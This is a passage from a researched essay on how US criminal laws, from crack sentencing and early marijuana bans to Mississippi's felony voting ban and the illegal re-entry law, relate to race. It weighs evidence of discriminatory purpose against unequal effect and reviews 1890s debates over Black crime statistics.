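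The Congressional Research Service's *Cocaine* reports that about 64 percent of people sentenced for trafficking powder in recent years were Hispanic, 27 percent were Black and 7 percent were white. More than three-quarters of the people sentenced for trafficking crack were Black. White people have recently been a small share of both groups, so the contrast is clearer between the mostly Black crack group, which received longer sentences, and the mostly Hispanic powder group than between Black and white dealers, the comparison people often make.

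The contrast alone does not prove that Congress meant to punish Black people more. Supporters of the law argued that crack was more addictive than powder and brought more violence, and some Black politicians also wanted tough penalties.

Congress's later decisions are more revealing. In 1995 the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed changing the crack penalties in its guidelines, and Congress rejected the proposal, according to a later Commission report. By then, members could see who was going to prison. The Commission's *2007 Report to the Congress* found that the penalties applied too broadly and fell mostly on lower-level offenders, but Congress did not narrow the crack-to-powder ratio until 2010. Its members were evidently willing to accept the racial gap for many years, whether or not they had wanted it in 1986.

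### Marijuana and Mexican immigrants

Marijuana is the hardest case because historians disagree about whether the supposed targets had much to do with the drug. In the common account, Mexican immigrants brought marijuana smoking to the United States in the early 20th century, and white Americans banned it out of hostility towards them.

The main scholarly source for this account is *The Forbidden Fruit and the Tree of Knowledge*, a 1970 article by two law professors, Bonnie and Whitebread. They searched newspapers from states that had banned marijuana and concluded that racial prejudice was the most prominent reason for the bans. They also found a fear, especially in New York, that people who could no longer get opiates or alcohol would switch to marijuana.

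Their best evidence comes from Montana in 1929. A doctor told a legislative committee that a Mexican farm worker who smoked a little marijuana "thinks he has just been elected president of Mexico" and sets out to execute his enemies. The local paper reported that everybody laughed and the committee recommended the bill.

Bonnie and Whitebread's evidence from other states is thinner. In Colorado that same year, the *Denver Post* reported for days on a Mexican man who had killed his stepdaughter. On 16 April it reported that he smoked marijuana, and on 21 April that the governor had signed a bill raising the penalties for it. The timing suggests a connection, but none of the coverage they found mentioned the bill before the governor signed it. In Texas, the one direct reference in the Austin paper called marijuana "a Mexican herb", which shows where people thought it came from, but not why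 lawmakers banned it. For Utah, they relied on the growth in Mexican immigration and the Mormon dislike of intoxicants.

El Paso fits the common account better. On New Year's Day in 1913, a Mexican man allegedly crazed by marijuana killed a policeman there. The killing led to a grand jury investigation and a city ban in 1915, according to Gieringer's *The Origins of Cannabis Prohibition in California*.

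But several states had banned cannabis before El Paso did. *Racial Myths of the Cannabis War* (Fisher, 2021) dates the first state ban to 1911, in Massachusetts, followed by California, Indiana, Maine and Wyoming in 1913. Vermont banned it in 1915. The 1910 census counted 29 Mexican Americans in Massachusetts and four in Maine and Vermont combined.

The New England laws did not use the word "marijuana" either. They banned *Cannabis indica*, a name people mostly associated with hashish from Asia. Fisher found no newspaper report of local marijuana smoking in any of the three states before its ban. He traces the laws largely to the New England Watch and Ward Society, which campaigned against anything it thought would corrupt the young. *The Origins of California's 1913 Cannabis Law* (Gieringer, 1999) reports that California's State Board of Pharmacy got its ban through as an obscure technical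 amendment that the press did not notice.

The historian Isaac Campos came to doubt the common account while studying marijuana in Mexico. *Introducing 'The Drug Page'* describes his search of digitised Mexican newspapers from 1880 to 1922, which found 763 articles that mentioned marijuana and more than 17,000 that mentioned alcohol. If few people in Mexico smoked marijuana, the habit is unlikely to have been so conspicuous among Mexican immigrants. Newspapers are an imperfect guide to what poor people smoked, but the earlier writers had even less evidence. Campos concluded that their theory rested on an "extremely flimsy" foundation.

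Many Mexicans also feared marijuana, believing it could cause instant madness and violence, and Mexico banned it nationwide in 1920, according to the publisher's description of Campos's *Home Grown*. Some of the frightening stories Americans told about the drug had therefore started in Mexico.

New Orleans had a real market for marijuana, but the smokers who worried its officials were not mainly Mexican. The city banned the drug in 1923, after reports that schoolchildren were using it. In *Mapping the Muggleheads*, Rathge (2018) examined 225 arrests from the next seven years and found that most suspects were young and white. He could include only arrests that the local newspaper covered in some detail, so the true mix might have been different.

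Many popular histories blame Harry Anslinger, who ran the Federal Bureau of Narcotics and campaigned for the first federal marijuana law in 1937. He was racist in private. His files included lurid stories about Black men, white women and marijuana, and he used a racial slur in a 1934 memo to his staff.

In public, Anslinger mostly warned parents that marijuana endangered their children. Fisher counted 18 marijuana-smoking attackers and thieves in Anslinger's best-known article, "Assassin of Youth". Anslinger did not mention the race or nationality of any of them, but described all but one as young. He also submitted to Congress a letter from a Colorado editor about "our degenerate Spanish-speaking residents", though Fisher found no sign that anyone paid attention to it at the time. By then, every state had banned the sale of marijuana without a prescription.

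Campos has found no evidence for another popular claim, that Anslinger or the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst chose the Spanish word "marijuana" to make the drug sound foreign, according to an excerpt from his website in Bunk's *1910s Cannabis Discourse and Prohibition*. He adds that the word was already spreading in the 1910s without their help.

The documents therefore support only part of the common account. Hostility to Mexicans does not explain the first state bans, but it probably helped bring about El Paso's ordinance and Montana's law, and it may have contributed to the heavier penalties in Colorado, which had already banned the drug in 1917. Fisher's strongest examples are states with almost no Mexican residents, so they do not show what motivated lawmakers in Texas. Bonnie still sees a connection, and told the University of Virginia that as marijuana spread further into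 the country, new bans were "clearly related to immigration", from the Caribbean as well as Mexico.

Why states banned marijuana is a separate question from whom police arrested for it decades later. Even if a law was passed to protect white teenagers in Boston, most of the people who got criminal records under it could be Black if police enforced it mainly in Black neighbourhoods.

### The remark attributed to John Ehrlichman

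Many people consider a confession attributed to John Ehrlichman, President Richard Nixon's chief domestic adviser, the best proof that drug laws had a racial purpose. Ehrlichman supposedly told the journalist Dan Baum in 1994 that the Nixon White House had two enemies, Black people and the antiwar left. The administration could not make it "illegal to be either against the war or black", as HuffPost quotes him, but it could get the public to associate hippies with marijuana and Black people with heroin, and then punish both drugs heavily. Police could then arrest the leaders of both groups and break up their meetings. He is also said to have admitted that the administration knew it was lying about the drugs.

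Baum interviewed Ehrlichman for a book on the drug war, published in 1996, but left the remark out. He explained that the book did not show him interviewing people, so the quotation did not suit its style, according to CelebStoner's *Nixon on the Drug War, Blacks, Gays, Hippies and Jews* (2016). The remark first appeared in a 2012 anthology and attracted little notice until Baum used it in a 2016 *Harper's* cover story. Ehrlichman had died in 1999 and could not confirm or deny it.

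His children told CNN (2016) that the quotation did not match what they knew of their father. Three former Nixon officials, whom IVN identifies as Jeffrey Donfeld, Jerome Jaffe and Robert DuPont, also disputed it and suggested he had been sarcastic. A reader's comment under *Drugs, Nixon and the Big Lie* (SHG, 2016), a post on a lawyer's blog, raises another doubt. The reader had searched Baum's 1996 book and found a similar statement about Nixon, the counterculture and Black people, but it was Baum's own commentary.

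The similar passage could mean that Baum drew on what Ehrlichman had told him, or that Baum's own words later ended up in the quotation. A recording or dated notes from 1994 would help to settle it. Baum said he had found the remark again in his old notes. Ehrlichman's family and former colleagues have reasons to protect his reputation, while Ehrlichman had reasons to make Nixon look bad, having gone to prison over Watergate. Even if the quotation is genuine, it is one bitter former aide's account, more than 20 years later, of what the White House had intended. It could not explain the marijuana bans, which were decades old when Nixon took office, or the cocaine law that Congress passed twelve years after he resigned.

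### Proving a racial purpose

Laws that name a group, broad laws that officials enforce selectively, bans on a custom and heavier penalties for one version of an offence can all mean that, of two people who do equally harmful or equally harmless things, only one gets a criminal record or a long sentence.

The evidence needed to prove that lawmakers or officials intended to target a minority differs from case to case. The wording of Mississippi's gun-licence rule was enough, as was the count of laundry owners refused permits in San Francisco.

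The case that a ban on a custom targeted a minority is stronger if lawmakers knew who followed the custom and if their stated reason does not fit the law, as with a health rule that left out women. Without such evidence, the ban may have had another purpose, as with the early cannabis laws in New England. To show that a heavier penalty for one form of an offence targeted a minority, there must be evidence that both forms do about the same harm and that lawmakers chose the penalty because of who committed that form. There is plenty of evidence that the 1986 cocaine law exaggerated the difference between crack and powder, but much less that Congress did so because of race.

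## Telling deliberate subjugation from unequal effect

Someone who says that a criminal law subjugates a minority may mean that lawmakers passed it to hold the group down, which is a claim about purpose. They may mean only that the law has that effect, whatever lawmakers intended. Or they may mean that the law survives because it has that effect, even if lawmakers passed it for an innocent reason, which is a claim about function.

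To prove purpose, a historian needs evidence of what lawmakers knew and wanted, such as speeches, drafts and the alternatives they rejected. To prove effect, the historian must compare the group with other people, or compare life under the law with life without it. Function is the hardest to prove. The historian must show that people with the power to repeal the law kept it for its effect on the group, rather than out of habit or because they thought it a good law. Showing that somebody benefits is not enough, since defence lawyers earn money from drug prosecutions but legislatures do not keep drug laws for their sake.

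### Crimes that cost a man his vote

Since 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment has barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. In 1890 Mississippi, which had a Black majority, held a convention to write a new constitution. The convention's president said, "We came here to exclude the Negro," according to a dissent in the federal appeals case *Harness v. Watson* (5th Cir. 2022).

One of the convention's methods was to rewrite the list of crimes that disqualified a man from voting. The new list was bribery, burglary, theft, arson, obtaining money or goods under false pretences, perjury, forgery, embezzlement and bigamy. It left out murder and rape, so a man convicted of either could still vote.

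Mississippi's supreme court explained the choice six years later in *Ratliff v. Beale*, which Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint. A sheriff had seized Ambus Beale's property because Beale had not paid the state's $2 poll tax. The judges had to decide whether every man owed the tax or only those who wanted to vote. They ruled for Beale, reasoning that the convention had meant the tax to keep Black men from voting and that more Black men would qualify if sheriffs forced everyone to pay.

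Chief Justice Cooper described the list of crimes as part of the same plan. He wrote that Black offenders were "given rather to furtive offenses than to the robust crimes of the whites". The federal constitution stopped the convention from discriminating against the race, he explained, so the convention had "discriminated against its characteristics" and the crimes supposedly typical of it. The delegates had deliberately used a criminal conviction as a substitute for race. Cooper was not criticising them, so his account is better evidence of their purpose than an opponent's accusation would be.

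In 1898 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's voting rules against a Black resident's challenge because the wording of the rules did not discriminate. He had shown "only that evil was possible under them", not that officials had applied them unfairly.

An all-white convention in Alabama wrote a similar list in 1901, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985). The convention's president said its aim was "to establish white supremacy in this State". John Burns, a planter and justice of the peace, had picked most of the listed crimes from cases in his own court, where nearly all the defendants were Black. They included vagrancy, living in adultery and wife beating. The convention also added any crime "involving moral turpitude", a phrase it did not define.

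By the 1980s, officials were still using that phrase to bar people who had written bad cheques, such as Carmen Edwards, who was Black, and Victor Underwood, who was white. Assaulting a police officer did not disqualify anyone from voting unless it was a felony. Edwards and Underwood sued. The state's lawyer admitted that race had played a part in 1901, but argued that the delegates had also wanted to exclude poor white voters. The justices answered that this additional purpose did not cancel the racial one, and unanimously struck down the rule for people with minor convictions.

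They also had evidence of unequal effect. An expert estimated that by January 1903 the list had disfranchised about ten times as many Black people as white people. In two large counties, Black residents were still at least 1.7 times as likely as white residents to lose the vote over offences too minor for state prison.

### What counts as proof of purpose

Edwards and Underwood needed the evidence of purpose because of *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a written test at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a racial gap alone does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Challengers must also prove a discriminatory purpose, though the gap can be part of their evidence.

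The Court made the test stricter in 1979. As the *Harvard Law Review* note *Beyond Intent* explains, officials must have acted because of the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Congress's long tolerance of the racial gap in crack sentences would therefore not meet the test without further evidence. Even if challengers prove that race was a motive, the government can win by showing that it would have passed the same law anyway.

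Warren McCleskey, a Black man on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer, tried to meet this test with statistics. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The Supreme Court's opinion in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) gave these rates of death sentences:

| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

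After the researchers adjusted for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high if the victim was white. The defendant's race made much less difference, multiplying the odds by 1.1.

The Court assumed that the study was sound but still ruled against McCleskey, five to four, holding that he had to prove someone had discriminated in his own case. Cheng (2001), in *Constitutional Risks to Equal Protection in the Criminal Justice System*, explains why this is hard to prove. A jury decides one case and disbands, so nobody can find a pattern in its decisions. Almost any single sentence has a plausible non-racial explanation, and discrimination may become visible only when researchers analyze hundreds of sentences together.

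Courts have reason to be cautious about such studies, because researchers can always have missed something that matters. Cheng asks how large a missing factor would have to be to explain the disparity. If police stop Black drivers five times as often as white drivers, broken tail lights are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

McCleskey also argued that Georgia had discriminated by keeping its death penalty despite knowing how unequally courts applied it. The justices replied that he would have to prove that legislators had enacted or maintained the law because of its racial effect. They therefore accepted that keeping a law could be discriminatory, but they did not accept a record of inaction as enough to prove it.

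Risk scores are even harder to challenge in this way. A formula has no motives, its designers can say they chose each factor for accuracy, and the judge who reads the score did not choose the factors. *Beyond Intent* proposes borrowing a rule from jury selection. Under that rule, if a defendant shows that a group is badly under-represented and that the selection process is open to abuse, the state must justify the result, and the defendant does not have to prove anyone's intent.

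### When lawmakers pass an old law again

The justices in the Alabama case did not decide whether the list would be valid if the state passed it again without a racial motive. Mississippi's list raised that question because the state had amended it. Voters approved removing burglary in 1950 and adding murder and rape in 1968.

Roy Harness and Kamal Karriem, two Black men, challenged the eight crimes that remained from the 1890 list. Harness had been convicted of forgery in 1986 and had since finished his sentence. Karriem had been convicted of embezzlement. The Fifth Circuit ruled against them ten to seven. The majority held that the 1968 vote had re-enacted the whole list, so only the motives of 1968 mattered. Harness and Karriem had conceded that there was "little reason to think" those motives were racial. The legislature had also been responding to a federal civil rights commission, which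 had criticised the list for leaving out murder and rape.

Judge James Graves pointed out in dissent that voters never had a chance to remove the other eight crimes. They could only choose whether the amendment would add murder and rape to the old list, and theft and forgery stayed on it either way. He also doubted that a virtually all-white electorate, in a state still resisting civil rights, could have rid the law of its original purpose.

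The majority's rule is reasonable because a state should be able to keep a sensible law even if racists wrote it, and a neighbouring state could pass the same list of crimes tomorrow. But whether a law is valid today is a different question from why it exists. People convicted of forgery lose the vote in Mississippi because of a choice made in 1890, and the 1968 ballot did not change that.

The judges also disagreed about the law's effect. Graves cited figures showing that almost 60 percent of the people convicted of listed crimes between 1994 and 2017 were Black, in a state that was about 36 percent Black. Judge James Ho replied that the right comparison was with everyone who had a felony conviction. Nobody claimed that the list fell more heavily on Black people than a ban on all felons would.

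Both comparisons can be correct. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white adults, 100 Black adults and 40 white adults have felony convictions. If the list covers half of each group's convictions, 50 Black and 20 white adults lose the vote. Black adults are two and a half times as likely to lose it, although the same share of felons in each group is disqualified.

Ho's comparison tests whether the choice of crimes widens the gap. He took the convictions as given and wrote that any racism in the justice system was "upstream" of the voting rule. That may settle the legal question, but Harcourt's critics and supporters still need to examine unequal enforcement. The comparison does suggest that the 1890 delegates' ideas about Black crime and white crime no longer add much to the gap.

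The evidence on the voting ban's function is mixed. In the mid-1980s a state task force considered extending the ban to all felonies but decided against it, and the legislature then rejected a similar proposal. Lawmakers who wanted to exclude as many Black voters as possible would probably have accepted the extension, though it would also have excluded more white voters.

The ban may still help one party. In *Will Mississippi's Jim Crow-era voting ban save GOP Senate seat?*, Hutzler (2026) reports that fewer than 100 votes separated the candidates for the US Senate on the morning after the November 2026 election. The ban kept an estimated 68,731 people from voting, 43,744 of them Black, and Black Mississippians usually vote for Democrats. Republican legislators therefore have a reason to keep the ban, but this does not prove that they keep it for that reason.

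Courts have left the ban in force. The Supreme Court declined to hear Harness and Karriem's case in 2023, over a dissent, according to the Mississippi Free Press's *U.S. Supreme Court Leaves Mississippi’s Jim Crow-Era Felony Voting Ban in Place*. Other residents argued that losing the vote for life was cruel and unusual punishment. A panel agreed 2–1 in 2023, but the full Fifth Circuit (2024) reversed that ruling. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in January 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hopkins v. Watson*.

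Virginians successfully challenged their state's ban on voting after a criminal conviction without having to prove that it was meant to discriminate. The law that readmitted Virginia to the Union after the Civil War limited the crimes for which the state could take away the right to vote. Early in 2026, a federal judge ruled that the state's much broader ban broke that law, according to Bedillion (2026), in *Virginia May Automatically Restore Voting Rights After Prison. What About Mississippi?* The ruling restored the vote to thousands of people. By the end of October, nobody had brought a similar suit in another southern state.

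### The crime of crossing the border

In 1929 Congress made it a crime to enter the United States without permission, or to return after deportation. *Santiago-Cruz v. United States of America* (Hartzler, 2025), a public defender's petition to the Supreme Court, describes how the law came about. Farm and factory owners wanted Mexican workers and had blocked attempts to set quotas on Mexican immigration, so their opponents in Congress turned to criminal penalties instead. One congressman said Mexicans were "poisoning the American citizen". At a House committee hearing on the "eugenical aspects" of deportation, the main witness compared the drafters of deportation laws to successful breeders of racehorses.

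Congress passed the law again in 1952 as part of a general immigration act. In 2021, a federal judge in Nevada dismissed a charge of illegal re-entry against Gustavo Carrillo-Lopez, a Mexican citizen whom the government had deported twice. The government had conceded that racism helped motivate the 1929 law, and the judge found that the 1952 Congress had copied the re-entry crime almost unchanged, except to make it harsher. Members of Congress, some of whom had also served in 1929, had debated other parts of the act at length but not this one. A Justice Department letter about the bill had used the slur "wetback".

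The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in *United States v. Carrillo-Lopez* (2023). The judges held that only the motives of the 1952 Congress counted, that courts must presume lawmakers acted in good faith, and that Congress had no duty to disown what an earlier Congress had intended. They thought the letter and the law's unequal effect were weak evidence of what members wanted.

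Other courts have agreed. The Tenth Circuit (2024) noted that it had joined four other appeals courts in upholding the re-entry law. The Seventh Circuit also upheld it in August 2024, according to ISBA's *U.S. v. Viveros-Chavez* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to review Carrillo-Lopez's case. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit (2026) applied the same reasoning to the crime of illegal entry.

The 1929 law clearly had a racial purpose, since even the government conceded it. Congress's purpose in 1952 is harder to determine. Members of Congress may stay silent about an old law because they like its effect on Mexicans, because they think people should not return after deportation, or because nobody has asked them to reconsider it. Hartzler treats the silence as a choice to carry the old purpose forward, but any of these reasons could explain it.

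The law still produces criminal records, whatever Congress wanted in 1952. A first illegal entry can bring up to six months in jail, which is enough for the conviction to count under the Public Safety Assessment's scoring manual, even if the person has never hurt or stolen from anyone.

### The federal retreat from rules about effect

Congress and federal agencies can forbid unequal effects even where the Constitution does not. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including most police departments and many courts. For decades, Justice Department rules under the Act also barred recipients from using methods with an unjustified disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals had no right to sue to enforce those rules, so residents had to persuade the government to act.

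In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to begin repealing disparate-impact rules. Its supporters argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers and officials to treat people differently by race to even out the results. The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its rules that December. The order left in place the separate ban on disparate impact in employment, because Congress wrote that ban into law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

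Under the old rules, the department could have asked a county to justify a risk score that kept more Black defendants in jail, without accusing anyone of racism. Under the revised rules, it needs evidence of intentional discrimination, which a score is unlikely to provide.

### Black support for harsher laws

Many Black Americans have wanted more policing and punishment, which complicates the view that criminal law is mainly a means of racial control. In *Race, Crime, and the Law* (1997), the law professor Randall Kennedy argued that Black Americans had suffered more from the state's failure to protect them from crime than from excessive punishment. The figures in McCleskey's case fit his argument, since Georgia's courts were most lenient towards people who killed Black victims. Most of those killers were Black, so in sparing Black defendants the courts also placed a lower value on Black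 lives.

James Forman Jr., a law professor and former public defender in Washington, D.C., described the choices of Black officials there in *Locking Up Our Own* (2017). In 1975 the city's mostly Black council considered replacing jail with a fine for possessing marijuana. Black ministers and officials helped defeat the proposal. Heroin had already devastated parts of the city, and they feared what another drug would do to its young people.

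The political scientist Michael Fortner found similar fears in Harlem. His *Black Silent Majority* (2015) describes how ministers and working- and middle-class residents campaigned for tougher action against dealers and addicts before New York passed its severe drug laws in 1973.

This evidence makes it hard to attribute all harsh laws to a wish to subjugate Black people, though some lawmakers may still have voted for them for that reason. A Harlem minister could support a bill because he wanted dealers off his street, while a legislator from elsewhere voted for it out of contempt for Harlem. Forman also found that many Black residents had asked for jobs, better schools and housing as well as more police, but they mostly got more police.

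In *The New Jim Crow* (2010), the civil rights lawyer Michelle Alexander bases her argument on the drug war's effects and function. She argues that it brought huge numbers of Black men into the prison system, and that their records then shut them out of voting, juries, jobs and public housing, much as segregation had done. She thinks indifference can sustain such a system without open hostility. She also denies that Black support for tough policing amounts to approval of the system, arguing that people whose only options are more crime or more prison have little choice.

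Alexander's reply works well for effect, since a law can do the same damage to a neighbourhood whether or not its residents asked for it. It is less persuasive on function, because residents' fear of crime also helps keep harsh laws in force. Forman objected in a 2012 article that the comparison with segregation leaves out violent crime, for which a large share of state prisoners are serving time. Segregation laws also applied to Black doctors and labourers alike, while prison falls far more heavily on Black men who did not finish school. To show that racial indifference keeps these laws in force, Alexander would need evidence that legislators repeal similar laws sooner when the people going to prison are white.

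## How crime statistics came to be read as facts about Black people

In 1890 Black people made up about 12 percent of the population of the United States and 30 percent of its prisoners. Muhammad's *The Condemnation of Blackness* traces how experts interpreted those two numbers. The second step of the argument, that people took crime figures for facts about a race, relies heavily on this book.

Harvard Magazine's *Profile of Harvard Kennedy School historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad* describes how social scientists took the prison figures in the 1890 census as objective, although racially motivated policing was already common. The census was the first to describe Black Americans a full generation after slavery. White Northerners, most of whom knew little about Black people, were wondering what sort of neighbours and citizens they would make. In Muhammad's account, experts and reformers over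 the following decades treated crime among Black people as a fault in the race, but blamed crime among European immigrants on slums and factory life. Immigrant districts got playgrounds and libraries, while Black districts mostly had to cope alone, under harsh policing.

Muhammad's argument is about how people explained the figures. It can be right even if Black Americans did commit more crime than white Americans in 1890, as some of the Black scholars who attacked the racial explanation thought.

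### What the prison count measured

Census takers recorded everyone who was in prison on 1 June 1890, a total of 82,329 people, according to the Census Bureau's *Report on Crime, Pauperism, and Benevolence in the United States*. A one-day count depends on how long people stay in prison as well as on how many are sent there. Suppose a county sends twelve white men to jail in a year, one after another, for a month each, and one Black man for the whole year. On any given day the jail holds one white prisoner and one Black prisoner, so half the prisoners in a one-day count would be Black, although twelve of the thirteen men sentenced that year were white.

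Roland Falkner, of the University of Pennsylvania, estimated how much this mattered. Falkner, in *Crime and the Census* (1897), used the length of prisoners' sentences to work out how many people of each group had probably entered prison during a year:

| Group | Average sentence | Share of sentenced prisoners | Estimated share of a year's arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.8 years | 29% | 19% |
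| Foreign-born white | 3.0 years | 20% | 29% |
| Native-born white | 3.7 years | 50% | 50% |

On these figures, the Black rate falls from about three times the rate for everyone else to less than twice. A later census of people who entered prison during 1904 supports his correction. About 16 percent of them were Black, according to numbers reproduced in Prison Culture's *Snippet from History #6*.

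The estimate does not show why Black prisoners had longer sentences. They may have committed more serious crimes, or judges may have punished them more harshly for the same crimes. A count of prison arrivals also includes only people the police caught and the courts convicted.

The 1890 prison total left out 14,846 young offenders, whom the census listed separately. Only five Southern states paid for juvenile reformatories that year, so a 15-year-old thief in Georgia was more likely than one in Massachusetts to end up among the adult prisoners. This probably raised the Black share of the prison total further, because about nine-tenths of Black Americans lived in the South.

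### Hoffman's argument for a racial trait

Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential Insurance Company, believed that his German birth freed him from American prejudice. In *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896), he argued that Black Americans were declining in health and morals and would eventually die out, and that the cause was race rather than the way they lived.

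His chapter on crime began with the census, in which Black men were about 10 percent of men over 15 but 29 percent of male prisoners and 38 percent of those held for crimes against the person. He found a similar excess in police and prison records from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Chicago and other places. The agreement among these sources made his case look stronger than it was, because they all counted people whom the police had arrested or the courts had imprisoned. If officials everywhere were quicker to arrest Black people, every source would show the same excess.

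To turn the excess into a racial trait, Hoffman had to rule out poverty. He acknowledged that many Black Chicagoans lived in slums among brothels and disreputable bars, but thought conditions there were "without question more severe" for Italians, Poles and Russians. If bad conditions caused crime, he reasoned, these immigrants should have had just as many arrests. The last column below divides each group's share of arrests by its share of the population:

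| Group in Chicago | Share of population, 1890 | Share of arrests | Arrests relative to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.3% | 9.8% | 7.5 |
| Italian | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| Irish | 6.4% | 10.3% | 1.6 |
| Russian | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.1 |
| Polish | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.8 |

Comparing groups is a sensible test only if they live in similar conditions. A Polish labourer could be poorer than his Black neighbour and still have a better chance of joining a union or getting a factory job. The police could also treat the two men differently. Hoffman's comparison did not rule out either possibility.

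He also argued that help was useless. Black church membership and school attendance had grown since emancipation, but so had the crime figures, and he concluded that neither religion nor education had improved Black people's morals. He warned that philanthropy that ignored self-help would make crime and poverty worse.

Hoffman had no good figures for rape, so he used the number of lynchings instead. Newspapers had reported 133 in 1886 and 236 in 1891. He assumed that most of the victims were Black men accused of rape, and treated the increase as a fair measure of a growing tendency among Black men to commit it. He was using killings by white mobs as evidence against the people they killed. He saw little danger of error, because white people who knew the race well believed there were "few who are convicted when innocent".

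### Kelly Miller's reply

Kelly Miller, a Black mathematician at Howard University, published a rebuttal the following year, *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. He praised the thoroughness of the research but thought Hoffman had reached his conclusion first and then collected facts to justify it.

Miller's first point about crime was that Southern courts were unfair. To avoid being accused of slander, he quoted a Virginian who was proud of his Southern ancestry. The Virginian described juries that acquitted guilty white men after seeing their families weep, and said that white men who killed Black people almost never served more than a few months in jail.

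Miller then argued that crime came from poverty and ignorance. He wrote that Black Americans belonged to the class that "commits the bulk of crime the world over", and that white people in the same position would have the same record. He added that immigrants, too, had a worse record than white people born in the United States.

He considered a comparison of regions his strongest argument. If Black people were criminal by nature, places with larger Black populations should have had more crime. But the census gave a rate of 833 per million people in the North Atlantic states and 832 in the South Atlantic states, which had a far larger Black population. New York's rate was almost twice South Carolina's. Because Southern officials might have enforced the law less strictly, he also compared two cities that he thought were equally strict. Washington was one-third Black and Boston was almost entirely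 white, yet Boston had slightly more arrests for its size.

This argument is weaker than Miller thought, because a region's total can be low when few of its white residents are in prison, even if many of its Black residents are. This was true of the South, where 6 of every 10,000 white people and 29 of every 10,000 Black people were in prison. The regional totals do show that a large Black population did not bring a high overall rate of imprisonment, contrary to what many white readers would have expected.

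The Northern figures were harder to explain. In Pennsylvania, Black people were 2 percent of the population and 16 percent of the recorded offenders. Miller replied that small groups tend to have high recorded crime rates. If a town had one Chinese resident and the police arrested him, the records would show that 100 percent of its Chinese population was criminal. He found the same pattern among immigrants in the South, where they were scarce. In Mississippi in 1880, foreign-born white people had a higher recorded crime rate than Black people.

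The Chinese example does not prove his point. A tiny group's rate can be very high after one arrest, or zero if the police arrest nobody. Chicago had 14,000 Black residents, too many for a few arrests to change their rate much. The Mississippi figures are more useful because they suggest that being an outsider can raise a group's rate, whatever its race.

Miller made a stronger argument when he pointed out that Black Northerners had two or three times the criminal record of Black Southerners. Race could not explain a difference between people of the same race. He also denied that the number of lynchings showed how common rape was, since at most a third of lynchings involved an accusation of rape.

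Miller closed with three objections to Hoffman's whole book. First, experts disputed the accuracy of the 1890 census. Second, most of Hoffman's evidence came from large cities, where less than 12 percent of Black Americans lived. Third, the upheaval that followed emancipation could explain the facts at least as well as race could, in which case the problems might be temporary. The last objection was the most damaging, because Hoffman had to show that race explained what history and poverty could not. Miller also noted that in 1892 Hoffman himself had blamed high Black death rates mainly on poverty, ignorance of the laws of health and bad housing.

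### The argument from the North

Walter Willcox, chief statistician at the Census Office, made a more careful version of the argument from Northern figures in *Negro Criminality* (1899). He accepted for the sake of argument that Southern courts were biased, and said he had never heard anyone claim the same of Northern courts. Yet the North had 69 Black prisoners per 10,000 Black residents and 12 white prisoners per 10,000 white residents, a wider gap than the South's.

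Northern courts could have been biased without Willcox having heard of it. *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899), a study by the Black sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, cited records from a Pennsylvania penitentiary earlier in the century. Over nineteen years, Black prisoners' sentences averaged about three years and seven months, and white prisoners' about two years and eight months. Differences in their crimes might explain the gap, but Willcox had not looked into it.

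Five years later, Willcox himself gave a better explanation of the Northern rates. In 1890 a Black New Yorker was about seven times as likely to be in prison as a Black Mississippian, but a white New Yorker was nine times as likely as a white Mississippian. Willcox concluded that cities sent more people of both races to prison, and that the North's Black population had proportionally fewer children and more men. This explains much of the difference between Black Northerners and Black Southerners, but not why Black New Yorkers had a higher rate than white ones.

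### Du Bois and Wells

Du Bois reviewed Hoffman's book in 1897, in the same journal issue as Falkner's article. In a larger study, *Some Notes on Negro Crime, Particularly in Georgia*, Du Bois (1904) used Falkner's estimate to conclude that Black Americans, about an eighth of the population, were responsible for nearly a fifth of the crime in 1890.

Du Bois did not excuse crime by Black people. He listed petty theft, drinking and poor training of children among their faults, but traced these to "perfectly evident historic causes", especially slavery. He also listed white people's faults, including a double standard in the courts, labour laws that trapped people who could not understand them, and the use of convicts to make money.

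He also quoted research by the sociologist Frances Kellor into how some Southern arrests came about. Justices of the peace often received a fee only if they convicted the defendant. A constable would pay a Black man, known as a "striker", to start a dice game, then arrest the players and share the profits with the striker and the justice. The players had broken the gambling law, but the resulting figures reflected the constable's efforts to make money more than how much Black people gambled.

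Monroe Work, who wrote the study's chapter on cities, tested the common belief that Black crime was rising rapidly. In the nine cities he followed most closely, Black arrest rates generally rose until the mid-1890s and then began to fall. He accepted that Black people had higher crime rates than white people, but argued that the proper comparison was with white people of the same class, for whom he had no figures.

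Some widely repeated claims about the census were wrong. A speaker at a national prison conference, a leading magazine, a governor of Georgia and Mississippi's governor, James Vardaman, all said that Black people who could read and write were more criminal than those who could not. Clarence Poe, a white newspaper editor in North Carolina, checked the 1890 figures and found 413 prisoners per 100,000 Black people who could read and write, compared with 489 per 100,000 who could not. Correcting the claim required no advanced statistics, but it had circulated for years, and opponents of Black schools used it. This supports Muhammad's view that many white readers accepted figures that confirmed what they already believed.

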